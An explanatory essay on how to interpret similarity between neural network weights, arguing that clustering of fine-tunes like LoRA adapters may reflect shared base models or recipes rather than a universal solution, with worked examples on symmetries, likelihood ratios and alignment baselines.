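# Shared training recipe or common solution? How to read similarity between neural network weights

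## Weights, training recipes and claims of convergence

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Researchers who compare the weights of separately trained networks often find them strikingly similar, and some have concluded that training leads all such networks to one underlying solution. Another possible explanation is that the networks had something in common before training began, such as the pretrained network they started from, a dataset, or a random seed. Either explanation could account for similar weights, so the similarity alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

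### Weight space

A network with only two weights can be plotted on graph paper as a single point, with the first weight as its horizontal position and the second as its vertical position. A network with a million weights is likewise one point in a space of a million dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but distance, direction and straight line keep their ordinary meanings in it. It is called weight space, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of all possible weight values. Training moves the network along a path through this space, from its starting weights to the weights it has when training stops. Each architecture has its own weight space, because a network with more or larger layers has more weights and so more dimensions, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between points in different spaces.

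Different points in weight space can represent the same function. A layer consists of units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Such a change is called a symmetry. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so even a tiny network has millions of exact equivalents in weight space.

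### What goes into a training recipe

A training recipe is the set of choices made before training starts. It includes the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers), the starting weights (either random numbers or the weights of an earlier network), and the training data and their order. It also includes the objective (the formula that scores the errors), the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each change and the length of training. The seed, also part of the recipe, is the initial number from which a computer produces its "random" choices. Reusing the seed in the same program gives the same random starting weights and the same shuffling of the data.

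Some authors divide the recipe differently. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, a dissertation on populations of networks, calls the hyperparameters their "generating factors". Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, treat the weights W as drawn from a distribution p(W | A, C, R), where A is the architecture, C the task or other condition, and R the training recipe in a narrower sense, together with the network's lineage. A thousand networks with the same A and nearly the same R sample only one slice of that distribution, so collecting more of them adds no information about what weights look like under a different R.

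### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most people who need a large network start from a pretrained one rather than from random weights. A laboratory has already trained this base model on a large, general body of data (pretraining), and users continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task (fine-tuning). If the base model's weights are Φ₀, the fine-tuned network's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the change made by fine-tuning. All networks fine-tuned from one base model therefore start from the same point in weight space. Such networks are very common. Wang and colleagues count more than a million public models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

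Fine-tuning all the weights is expensive. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion of them, and a full copy for each task takes up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base model frozen and training only a small addition to some of its weight matrices (the tables of numbers that connect one layer to the next):

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number such as 4. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant. Together, the thin matrices B and A are a LoRA adapter.

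A small example shows how low-rank adapters reduce storage. Let B be the column (1, 2, 3) and A the row (4, 5, 6). Their product is a table of nine numbers with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so six stored numbers produce nine. The limitation is that every row must be a multiple of the same row, which is what rank 1 means. The saving is much greater for large matrices. An attention matrix in GPT-3 measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304, or one for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of the model's 96 layers, training about 19 million weights in all, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

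Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted network starts as an exact copy of its base model. Zeros in both would not work, because the training signal for each matrix is multiplied by the other and neither would change. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) describes this start as the standard procedure, and it was still the usual one when *BaLoRA* (2026) appeared. The random seed therefore determines A's starting values, whatever the adapter is for.

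### Principal component analysis and explained variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual tool for checking whether hundreds of points cluster in a space of millions of dimensions. It works the same way in two dimensions as in a million.

Four networks with two weights each can be plotted as points, for example at (2, 2), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (8, 8). These points form a cloud stretched from lower left to upper right. PCA first moves the origin to their average, (5, 5), then finds the direction along which they spread out most, here the rising diagonal. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and in two dimensions there is only one candidate.

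The squared distances of the four points from the average add up to 18 + 2 + 2 + 18 = 40. Measured only along the diagonal, they add up to 36, because the two outer points lie on the diagonal and keep their 18 each, while the two inner points lie on the perpendicular through the average and contribute nothing. The first component therefore explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance. Each network could be described by its position along the diagonal, using one number instead of two and losing the other 10%.

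A figure like that 90% describes how the networks differ from one another. It leaves out whatever they have in common at the average, because PCA subtracts the average before measuring anything. Points on the same line can also be far apart. For example, (2, 2) and (8, 8) are both exactly on the diagonal, but they are farther apart than any other pair of the four points.

With real networks, the line becomes a subspace, a flat region with few dimensions inside a space with very many. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, look for one in each layer separately. They stack the matching weight matrices of all the networks, subtract the mean, and keep the fewest directions that together explain a chosen share of the variance. In the simplest version of their method, each point is a single column (or row) of a matrix rather than a whole network,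 and the points are pooled across every network in the collection. A "shared subspace" of this sort means that the columns are built from a few common directions, which two networks can combine in completely different ways.

### Four meanings of "the same solution"

Convergence in the strictest sense means identical weights. Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights are the same in every other respect too. Researchers usually use a looser definition, such as weights that match after reordering the neurons, or weights that lie in the same subspace.

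Identical behaviour, meaning equal outputs for equal inputs, is at the other end of the scale. It is the easiest similarity to check and reveals the least about what goes on inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clean example with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the other from ordinary training with that picture as its target. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be drawn as an image, which let Kumar and colleagues compare the insides of the two networks, and they differ radically. The evolved network builds the skull from fairly tidy, separable parts. In the trained network,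 pieces of a single concept are scattered over unconnected neurons and mixed with other concepts. This is a toy domain, but one counterexample is enough to show that identical behaviour does not guarantee identical insides.

A network's internal representation, the pattern of activity that each input produces in a layer, lies between its weights and its behaviour. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares representations by which inputs each network places near one another. If two networks both put cats close to dogs and far from lorries, their representations are to that extent aligned, even if the networks have different architectures and share no weight space. Anyone making such a comparison must decide which differences to ignore. Two representations that differ only by a rotation usually count as equivalent, though *Similarity of Neural Network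 Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes no sense where individual axes carry a meaning. It also warns against inferring similar behaviour from similar representations, or the reverse, because networks can be alike in one and differ in the other. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

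The remaining meaning, the same algorithm, is the hardest to pin down. Researchers have debated it using a small task, modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face (on a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 7 comes back round to 0). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the hyperparameters or the starting weights produce networks that add in different ways. Both methods named in the title place the two numbers on a circle. The "Clock" networks add the two angles, while the "Pizza" networks compute the answer from the midpoint between the two positions.

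McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders. In the networks, on their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and the answer is the number the sets share. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

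The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ in detail, and the disagreement is about which level of description counts. This matters for claims of convergence because a sufficiently abstract description fits every network that does the task. For example, "add correctly" describes every network that adds correctly. A claim that networks converge on one algorithm is meaningful only if it includes the level of description at which they are supposed to agree, and preferably a description of what a network that failed to agree would look like.

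### Three claims of convergence

A convergence claim is the claim that separately trained networks arrive at a common solution because the task or the data require it, and would still reach it under a different training recipe. Three such claims have been especially influential, and they concern different kinds of similarity.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. This universality claim is about representations and algorithms. They called it speculative and their evidence anecdotal. That evidence was mainly curve detectors they had found in several image-recognition networks of different design.

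Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is only about representations. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives, or on images in one case and text in the other. They mention weights only briefly, noting that networks with the same architecture often end up in the same low-error region of weight space, in some cases only after their neurons are reordered.

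Kaushik and colleagues argue that the weights of many networks of a given architecture come to share a low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights, task or data. They call this the universal weight subspace hypothesis. Their evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and about 500 Vision Transformers, a type of image-recognition network.

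Those 500 adapters each learned a different task, but they all have the same architecture and the same frozen base model. If their weights resemble one another, the resemblance may be a common solution, or it may be recipe clustering, which is similarity that exists only because the recipes share an ingredient. Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate the individual factors to future work. Five hundred more adapters for Mistral-7B would not settle the question, since they would share the same ingredients. We would need to know whether the networks would still be alike if they had been trained differently, and the collection contains no such networks.

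## The argument from clustering to a common solution

The inference from similar weights to a common solution depends on several assumptions. It is easier to judge with those assumptions written out as premises:

1. The networks are close together in weight space.
2. The measure of closeness did not create that result.
3. The networks are independent of one another in the relevant respects.
4. A different training recipe would have led to the same place.
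5. Therefore, the networks have reached a common solution.

### What would defeat each premise

The networks may be close, but in a weaker sense than the conclusion requires. Kaushik and colleagues describe networks that share a subspace, but such networks can still end at different points.

High similarity is an artifact of the measure if the measure would give equally high scores to networks with nothing in common. Researchers can check for this by computing a null baseline, and they also have to allow for symmetries.

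Independence fails if the networks share an ingredient that could make them similar by itself, such as a base model or a seed. The networks only need to be independent in the relevant respects, because any two networks share something. Two training runs in the same building share an address, for example, but we don't expect that to make their weights similar. Whether networks are independent depends mostly on their history, which closer study of the finished weights may not reveal.

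The premise about a different recipe fails if another reasonable recipe produces a network that does the task equally well but whose weights lie outside the cluster. The recipe has to be reasonable because an optimiser with absurd settings may never learn the task, and that failure would not be evidence about solutions. Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to state which recipes the claim covers. Direct comparisons of weights can support the claim of a common solution only within a single architecture.

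Independence concerns the networks in the collection, whereas the premise about a different recipe concerns networks that may not exist yet. The 500 Mistral-7B adapters are not independent, because they have the same base model. If adapters for a different base model turned out to share the same subspace, the conclusion would be true, but the original 500 adapters would still have been poor evidence for it.

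### How much clustering shows

Probability theory offers a way to measure how weak a piece of evidence is. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a researcher finds that many networks fine-tuned from one base model cluster together, and wants to know whether they have reached a common solution or are similar only because of their shared recipe. Suppose also that clustering has a probability of 0.95 under a common solution and 0.90 under the shared recipe alone. All figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the researcher began with even odds, the probability of a common solution rises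 only from 50% to about 51%, so the clustering is very weak evidence for one.

It is a mistake to look only at the 0.95. The networks do cluster, as a common solution predicts, but a shared training recipe predicts clustering nearly as strongly.

Now suppose the researcher varies the recipes, and clustering has a probability of 0.90 under a common solution but 0.05 if shared ingredients caused the earlier similarity. If the networks still cluster, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a 50% probability of a common solution rises to about 95%. The table includes the outcomes in which the networks do not cluster.

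| Recipes | Result | Probability under a common solution | Probability under shared recipe alone | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a common solution, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Clustering | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Shared | No clustering | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Varied | Clustering | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |
| Varied | No clustering | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 10% |

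If the networks share a training recipe, a failure to cluster would be more informative than clustering, because it would halve the odds of a common solution. Even with the ratio of 18, a sceptic who started with a 10% probability of a common solution would end at only 67%.

### Five hundred networks or one?

A large collection of adapters does not by itself make up for a weak likelihood ratio. Ratios of 0.95/0.90 from 500 adapters would multiply to more than 500 billion, which would be overwhelming evidence, but they can be multiplied this way only if the adapters are independent.

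The multiplication is a mistake, for a reason Stegenga and Menon (2017) set out in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that if you already knew which hypothesis was true, one result would not change the probability of the next. Adapters for the same base model fail this condition. Once the first few have turned out similar, the next will almost certainly be similar too, whichever hypothesis is true, so its own likelihood ratio is close to 1.

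Stegenga and Menon use the term "pseudorobustness" for cases in which several lines of evidence seem to support a hypothesis independently but depend on something in common. One of their examples is the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it in samples prepared in several ways, with both electron and light microscopes, and apparently even in living bacteria. Biochemists purified mesosomes, and research on their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists eventually decided that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new methods of preparing the bacteria.

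Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth. If there are n observations and every pair has correlation r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the precision of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. It is n when r = 0 and falls to 1 when r = 1, because every measurement then repeats the first.

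For 500 fine-tunes with a correlation of 0.9 (again an illustrative figure), the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.9 = 450.1, so they count as about 1.1 independent networks for a claim about training in general. Adding more fine-tunes barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1 here. Spreading the same 500 over ten unrelated base models, with fifty fine-tunes each, would raise the effective sample size to about 11.

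The correlation depends on what the claim is about. For a claim about training in general, r = 0.9 means that 90% of the variation in some feature of the weights is between recipes and 10% is among networks with the same recipe. The formula also assumes one number per network and the same correlation for every pair, so it is only a rough guide for networks with millions of weights.

Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, treating each society as a separate case. Francis Galton asked how many of them had taken their customs from a common source, since copies of one original should not count as separate cases.

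The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described the equivalent problem for species in 1985. Forty species might form two groups of twenty close relatives, one descended from an ancestor with a large body and brain, the other from an ancestor with a small body and brain. Body size and brain size would then be correlated across the forty species, but the correlation may come only from the difference between the two ancestors, with the traits evolving independently since. Felsenstein's remedy was to compare the changes that took place after lineages split. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuned networks is to compare only ΔΦ, the change from the base model. This removes the inherited weights, but not the base model's influence on which changes training makes.

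Climate models are a closer parallel, because people build them and reuse the parts. Climate projections often average the models with equal weight, as though each were independent. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperatures or rainfall. Models from the same institution were strongly alike, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. In a sequel, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models in the next generation also had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code. In both papers, the clusters are evidence of shared ancestry, but someone who didn't know the models' history could have mistaken the same clusters for independent agreement about the climate.

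### Which differences are worth having

If more networks of the same kind add little, we have to decide how much variety the collection needs and of what kind. Scientists and philosophers have studied this as robustness analysis, the practice of checking whether a result still holds when the method that produced it changes.

The best-known early account is by the population biologist Richard Levins, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every usable model of a population makes false simplifications, so a result may come from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that the result does not depend on any one model's simplifications.

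Levins also gave an example of agreement that should not convince anyone, because the two models agree through a shared accidental feature. Both imply that a higher intrinsic growth rate leads to a smaller average population. But in both, a higher growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended that as part of the meaning of "growth rate", and it may or may not be true of real animals. Adding outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

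Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, later put the reasoning in symbols. Let C be the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that vary, and R the result. If C together with each V implies R, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C by itself implies R. If the Vs don't cover every alternative, a wider range of them still gives more confidence that C implies R.

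For neural networks, R is the clustering and C is everything the networks have in common. For the 500 Mistral-7B adapters, C includes the weights of Mistral-7B and the LoRA method. The adapters were trained on different tasks, so the collection is evidence against the idea that they are similar because they learned the same task. But it cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of any deeper structure, because both would be present in every adapter.

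A simple argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt might suggest that the ideal collection would contain networks with nothing in common. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) reports the argument. If each of n methods has probability p of being wrong, and they fail independently, the probability that they are all wrong is pⁿ. Three such methods that are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong together 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would make every method wrong, the probability that they are all wrong is at least 10%, however many methods there are.

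Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong standard, because good scientific evidence often doesn't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that pollen, so he tried pollen from other plants. It moved too, but the cause might have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. They also moved. These experiments had nearly everything in common, including the water. Each new one was valuable because it changed the one thing needed to rule out a remaining explanation. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such results as evidence that the motion came from movements within the liquid.

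On Schupbach's account, a difference matters only if it separates the favoured explanation from a rival. A second set of networks could differ from the first only in its base model and still be an excellent test of whether the base model explains the clustering.

Schupbach also calculates the gain from eliminating a rival explanation. When the two explanations exclude each other, the gain depends on the rival's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave the evidence. In the earlier example, the shared recipe had a prior probability of 0.5 and gave clustering a probability of 0.90, so this product is 0.45, almost as large as the 0.475 for a common solution. Ruling it out would therefore greatly strengthen the case for a common solution. A rival with a prior probability of 1% and the same fit would have a product of 0.009, so ruling it out would make little difference. Lehtinen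 reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, where showing that a change makes no difference adds very little if researchers already expected that result. A slightly different learning rate may well be a change of that kind, though the Clock and Pizza networks are a reason not to assume so.

### Whether agreement among models confirms anything

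Some critics think that robustness analysis proves much less than its users suppose. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a result implied by every model in a set must be true if one of the models is true, but scientists are rarely in that position. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) describes the wider complaint that this is a non-empirical form of confirmation, in which scientists compare their own equations with one another and then claim to have learned something about the world.

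Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had misdescribed the logic. The models are partly true and partly false, and we vary them to find out what follows from the part they share. Observation is still needed, both to choose that part and to test its predictions. Weisberg argues that results established this way are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence.

Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected again in 2025, arguing that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen answers that real scientists are not perfect reasoners and do learn from it. But he concedes that robustness raises the probability of a conclusion without necessarily making it high.

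Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as Brown's, where movements in the liquid would explain why the particles moved, but argues that it often fails for models. If several epidemic models predict that a treatment will end an outbreak, the treatment's real-world success cannot by itself explain what happened inside the models. The models would also have to be reliable for that kind of prediction.

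Trained networks count as experiments in this sense as long as the claim is about training, because a training run is a real event and the final weights are an observation of its result. The objection that agreement is non-empirical is therefore weak against the claim that networks converge, but stronger against the further claim that they converge on something correct, such as the shared model of reality that Huh and colleagues propose. Agreement between networks can be evidence that they share a model, but they can also share errors, and finding those errors requires comparing the model with reality.

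Networks are not independent just because they are experiments. In one of Harris's examples, a detective knows that either everyone in a room saw a murder or nobody did, and that they have all committed to giving the same answer. After the first person names a suspect, the detective learns nothing by questioning the others. Similarly, after examining one fine-tune that barely moved from its base model, we learn little by examining others like it from the same base. Harris also describes a room in which at most one person can have seen the murder. If people there name the same suspect without having colluded, their agreement is some evidence, because it makes it more likely that the real witness would name that suspect too.

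### Convergence within one recipe

The best defense of convergence claims is to narrow them. If the adapters for one base model do share a low-dimensional subspace, that finding holds whatever its cause, and it could be useful. A company with thousands of these adapters could store a few coordinates for each one instead of two full matrices. Because so many people fine-tune the same popular base models, a finding limited to one of them may still apply to a lot of practical work.

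Limiting the claim to adapters for Mistral-7B also improves the statistics, because the shared base model is then part of the subject rather than a source of correlation. If the adapters are otherwise unrelated, 500 of them count as 500 independent samples. The original argument then claims too much, since the evidence may support "adapters for this model share a subspace" well, but it does not support "neural networks share a subspace" well. The narrower claim still needs a sound measure, but it no longer needs the premise that a different recipe would have led to the same subspace.

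The two explanations can also both be true. A recipe always helps cause a network's weights, even when those weights are a common solution. If many different optimisers steer networks towards the same structure because it suits the task, that structure is a common solution that each optimiser helped to cause. A base model may also have learned a structure that any good base model would learn, which all its fine-tunes then inherited. This is why the rival in the likelihood example was the shared recipe *alone*. Schupbach makes the related point that logically compatible explanations still compete for support, because once one of them accounts for the evidence, that evidence gives no further reason to accept the other.

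Both explanations are true of eyes. Vertebrates inherited eyes with a lens and a retina from a common ancestor, so thousands of vertebrate species are little better than one as evidence that seeing well requires that design. Octopuses have strikingly similar eyes, but their last common ancestor with vertebrates had, at most, a very simple light-sensitive organ. One octopus species is therefore better evidence of a common solution than another thousand vertebrate species would be, even though vertebrates have the same solution.

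## How the measure can create or hide similarity

Two networks can compute the same function even if their weights are far apart. Two unrelated sets of random numbers can look almost identical if the person comparing them can choose how to line them up. A similarity score, high or low, therefore means little until we have tested the measure on networks whose relationship we already know.

### Same function, distant weights

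Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weight. The incoming weights are 2 and −5, and the outgoing weights are 3 and 1. For x = 1, the first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. For x = −1, the neurons give 0 and 5, so the output is 5.

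Swapping the neurons changes the list of weights from (2, −5, 3, 1) to (−5, 2, 1, 3), but the outputs are still 6 and 5 because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The distance between the two lists is √(49 + 49 + 4 + 4), or about 10.3. A useless network with all four weights at zero is only about 6.2 from either list, so by plain distance the original network is more similar to the useless one than to its own reordered copy.

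ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weight by a positive number c, its activity is c times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the change. The third row of the table shows this for the first neuron with c = 10.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
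| Original | 2, −5 | 3, 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | −5, 2 | 1, 3 | 6 | 5 | 10.3 |
| First neuron rescaled | 20, −5 | 0.3, 1 | 6 | 5 | 18.2 |
| Midpoint of original and swapped | −1.5, −1.5 | 2, 2 | 0 | 6 | 5.1 |

A layer has only a finite number of orderings, but c can be any positive number, so two equivalent networks can be arbitrarily far apart. With c = 1,000, the distance is nearly 2,000. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the midpoint is closer to the original than either equivalent network is but computes a different function.

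Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a similar freedom in their attention layers. These layers determine which words to connect by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. Rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every product unchanged. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) shows that for an adapter on the query weights to have the same effect on the rotated model, its factor B must rotate too, while A stays the same. Two adapters could therefore look unrelated even though they make the same change to functionally identical base models.

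### Stored factors and their products

LoRA adapters have a symmetry of their own. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. At rank 1, R is a single number. Take the earlier adapter with B = (1, 2, 3) and A = (4, 5, 6), and let R = −1. The stored factors become (−1, −2, −3) and (−4, −5, −6), the exact opposites of the originals, but their product is the same table of nine numbers. A program that averaged the stored factors of these two identical adapters would get zeros in both places and delete everything they had learned. At rank 8, R holds 64 numbers and can also mix the columns of B with one another.

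*LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most of the usual LoRA optimisers update an adapter differently if one factor is multiplied by a number and the other divided by it, even though this leaves the adapter unchanged. The stored factors therefore depend partly on arbitrary choices of scale.

Comparing stored factors can also exaggerate similarity. Suppose two adapters both have A = (4, 5, 6), but one has B = (1, 2, 3) and the other has B = (3, 0, −1). The two B columns are at right angles, since 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 3 × (−1) = 0, so the products BA are too. A researcher who compared only A would report a perfect match between two weight changes whose cosine similarity is zero.

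For adapters on the same base model, comparing the products BA avoids both errors. *W2T* (2026) puts each product into a standard form using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size. The sizes are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors.

We can also compare the subspaces that the factors span. Zhu and colleagues choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the columns of each B, and score the overlap between the two sets from 0 to 1. Replacing B with BR leaves this score unchanged, because the new columns span the same subspace, as *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves. But the score doesn't measure what an adapter does inside its subspace. Two adapters with the same A but factors B and −B score 1, although they change the weights in opposite directions.

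### Undoing the permutation

For ordinary networks, researchers try to undo the reordering of neurons before they compare weights. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, once suitably reordered, can be joined by straight lines in weight space along which the error does not rise. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

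The rise in error along the line is called the loss barrier. In the table, the original and swapped networks have a barrier between them because their midpoint gives the wrong answers. Swapping the neurons back removes the barrier, since every point on the line is then the same network.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to search for the reordering. One method, weight matching, looks for the permutation of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ permutations, far too many to try them all. The algorithm therefore fixes every layer but one, finds the best order for that layer, moves on to another, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes. A second method, activation matching, pairs neurons that respond most alike to the same inputs.

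Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights with the data in different orders. After matching, the barrier fell to zero for networks that classify handwritten digits and for wide enough networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it fell by 67%. They could not remove the barrier early in training or between narrow networks. They also built networks by hand that fit their data but that no permutation can connect. They concluded that the effect comes from the training procedure, which is roughly the recipe, and not from the architecture.

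The size of the barrier also depends on how one averages the networks. *REPAIR* (2022) rescales the activity inside the averaged network, and this alone cut the barrier between two aligned ImageNet networks from 76% to 20%.

Reordering neurons can nearly remove the barrier between two networks while leaving their weights far apart. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024), weight matching reduced the distance between networks by about 20% on handwritten digits, 18% on pictures of clothing, and only 7% on CIFAR-10, even where the barrier nearly disappeared. The permutations mainly lined up the singular vectors with the largest singular values, which have the most influence on a layer's output.

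*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) describes a test in which weight matching had to align three networks with shuffled copies of themselves, so the correct permutation was known. Weight matching recovered it every time, leaving a distance of about zero. This suggests that most of the distance Ito and colleagues measured did not arise because the search missed a better permutation. The test is not conclusive, because finding an exact copy is easier than finding the best approximate match. Some of the distance could also come from other symmetries, such as scaling.

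Pairwise matches are also not enough to show that a collection of networks shares a single solution. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that in the earlier evidence, each network could have a different permutation for each partner. A single solution would require one permutation per network that works with all the others at once.

### Why a search needs its own baseline

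If two networks each have 1,000 neurons with one random weight per neuron, the correlation between their two lists of weights will be about zero. An alignment program can then reorder the second list to match the first as closely as possible. It will pair the smallest weight with the smallest and the largest with the largest, which raises the correlation above 0.99. Neither network has learned anything, so all of the similarity comes from the reordering.

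Real neurons have many weights each, which makes accidental matches much harder to find, but the effect does not vanish. *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for the maximal overlap* (2022) gives its size for two independent random graphs, which are sets of points joined at random by lines called edges. If each graph has n points and each possible edge exists with probability n^(−α), for α between ½ and 1, the best way of matching the points makes about n/(2α − 1) edges coincide when n is very large. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.75, each graph has about 50,000 edges. An arbitrary matching makes about 50 of them coincide, whereas the formula for the best matching gives 20,000. The formula is exact only in the limit, but finding 15,000 coinciding edges after searching for the best matching would clearly not be evidence of a common structure.

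The remedy is to run the same search on data with no real relationship and see how high the score gets. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this for representations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair, so two networks with 50 layers each offer 2,500 chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its response to a cat may be paired with the other's response to a lorry. After each shuffle, they redo the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair. A score counts as evidence only if it beats nearly all the scores from shuffled data.

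Their correction also accounts for the higher scores that wide networks get by chance on many measures. With both corrections, most of the convergence that earlier work had reported on global measures of similarity disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are close neighbours remained.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) applies the same principle to matching individual features between models. The test uses recordings of the features' activity over time as the models processed episodes of the television series *Friends*. It shifts one model's whole recording in time by each of 12,044 different amounts and solves the matching problem again after each shift. Neighbouring moments in a recording tend to be alike, and shifting preserves this similarity, which an ordinary shuffle would destroy.

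One baseline for trained weights is a pair of untrained networks. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained two fully connected networks, found the permutation that aligned them, and then applied the same permutation to their random starting weights. The average of these two untrained networks classified pictures of clothing well above chance. A low barrier between trained networks of this kind therefore cannot be due entirely to what they learned in training.

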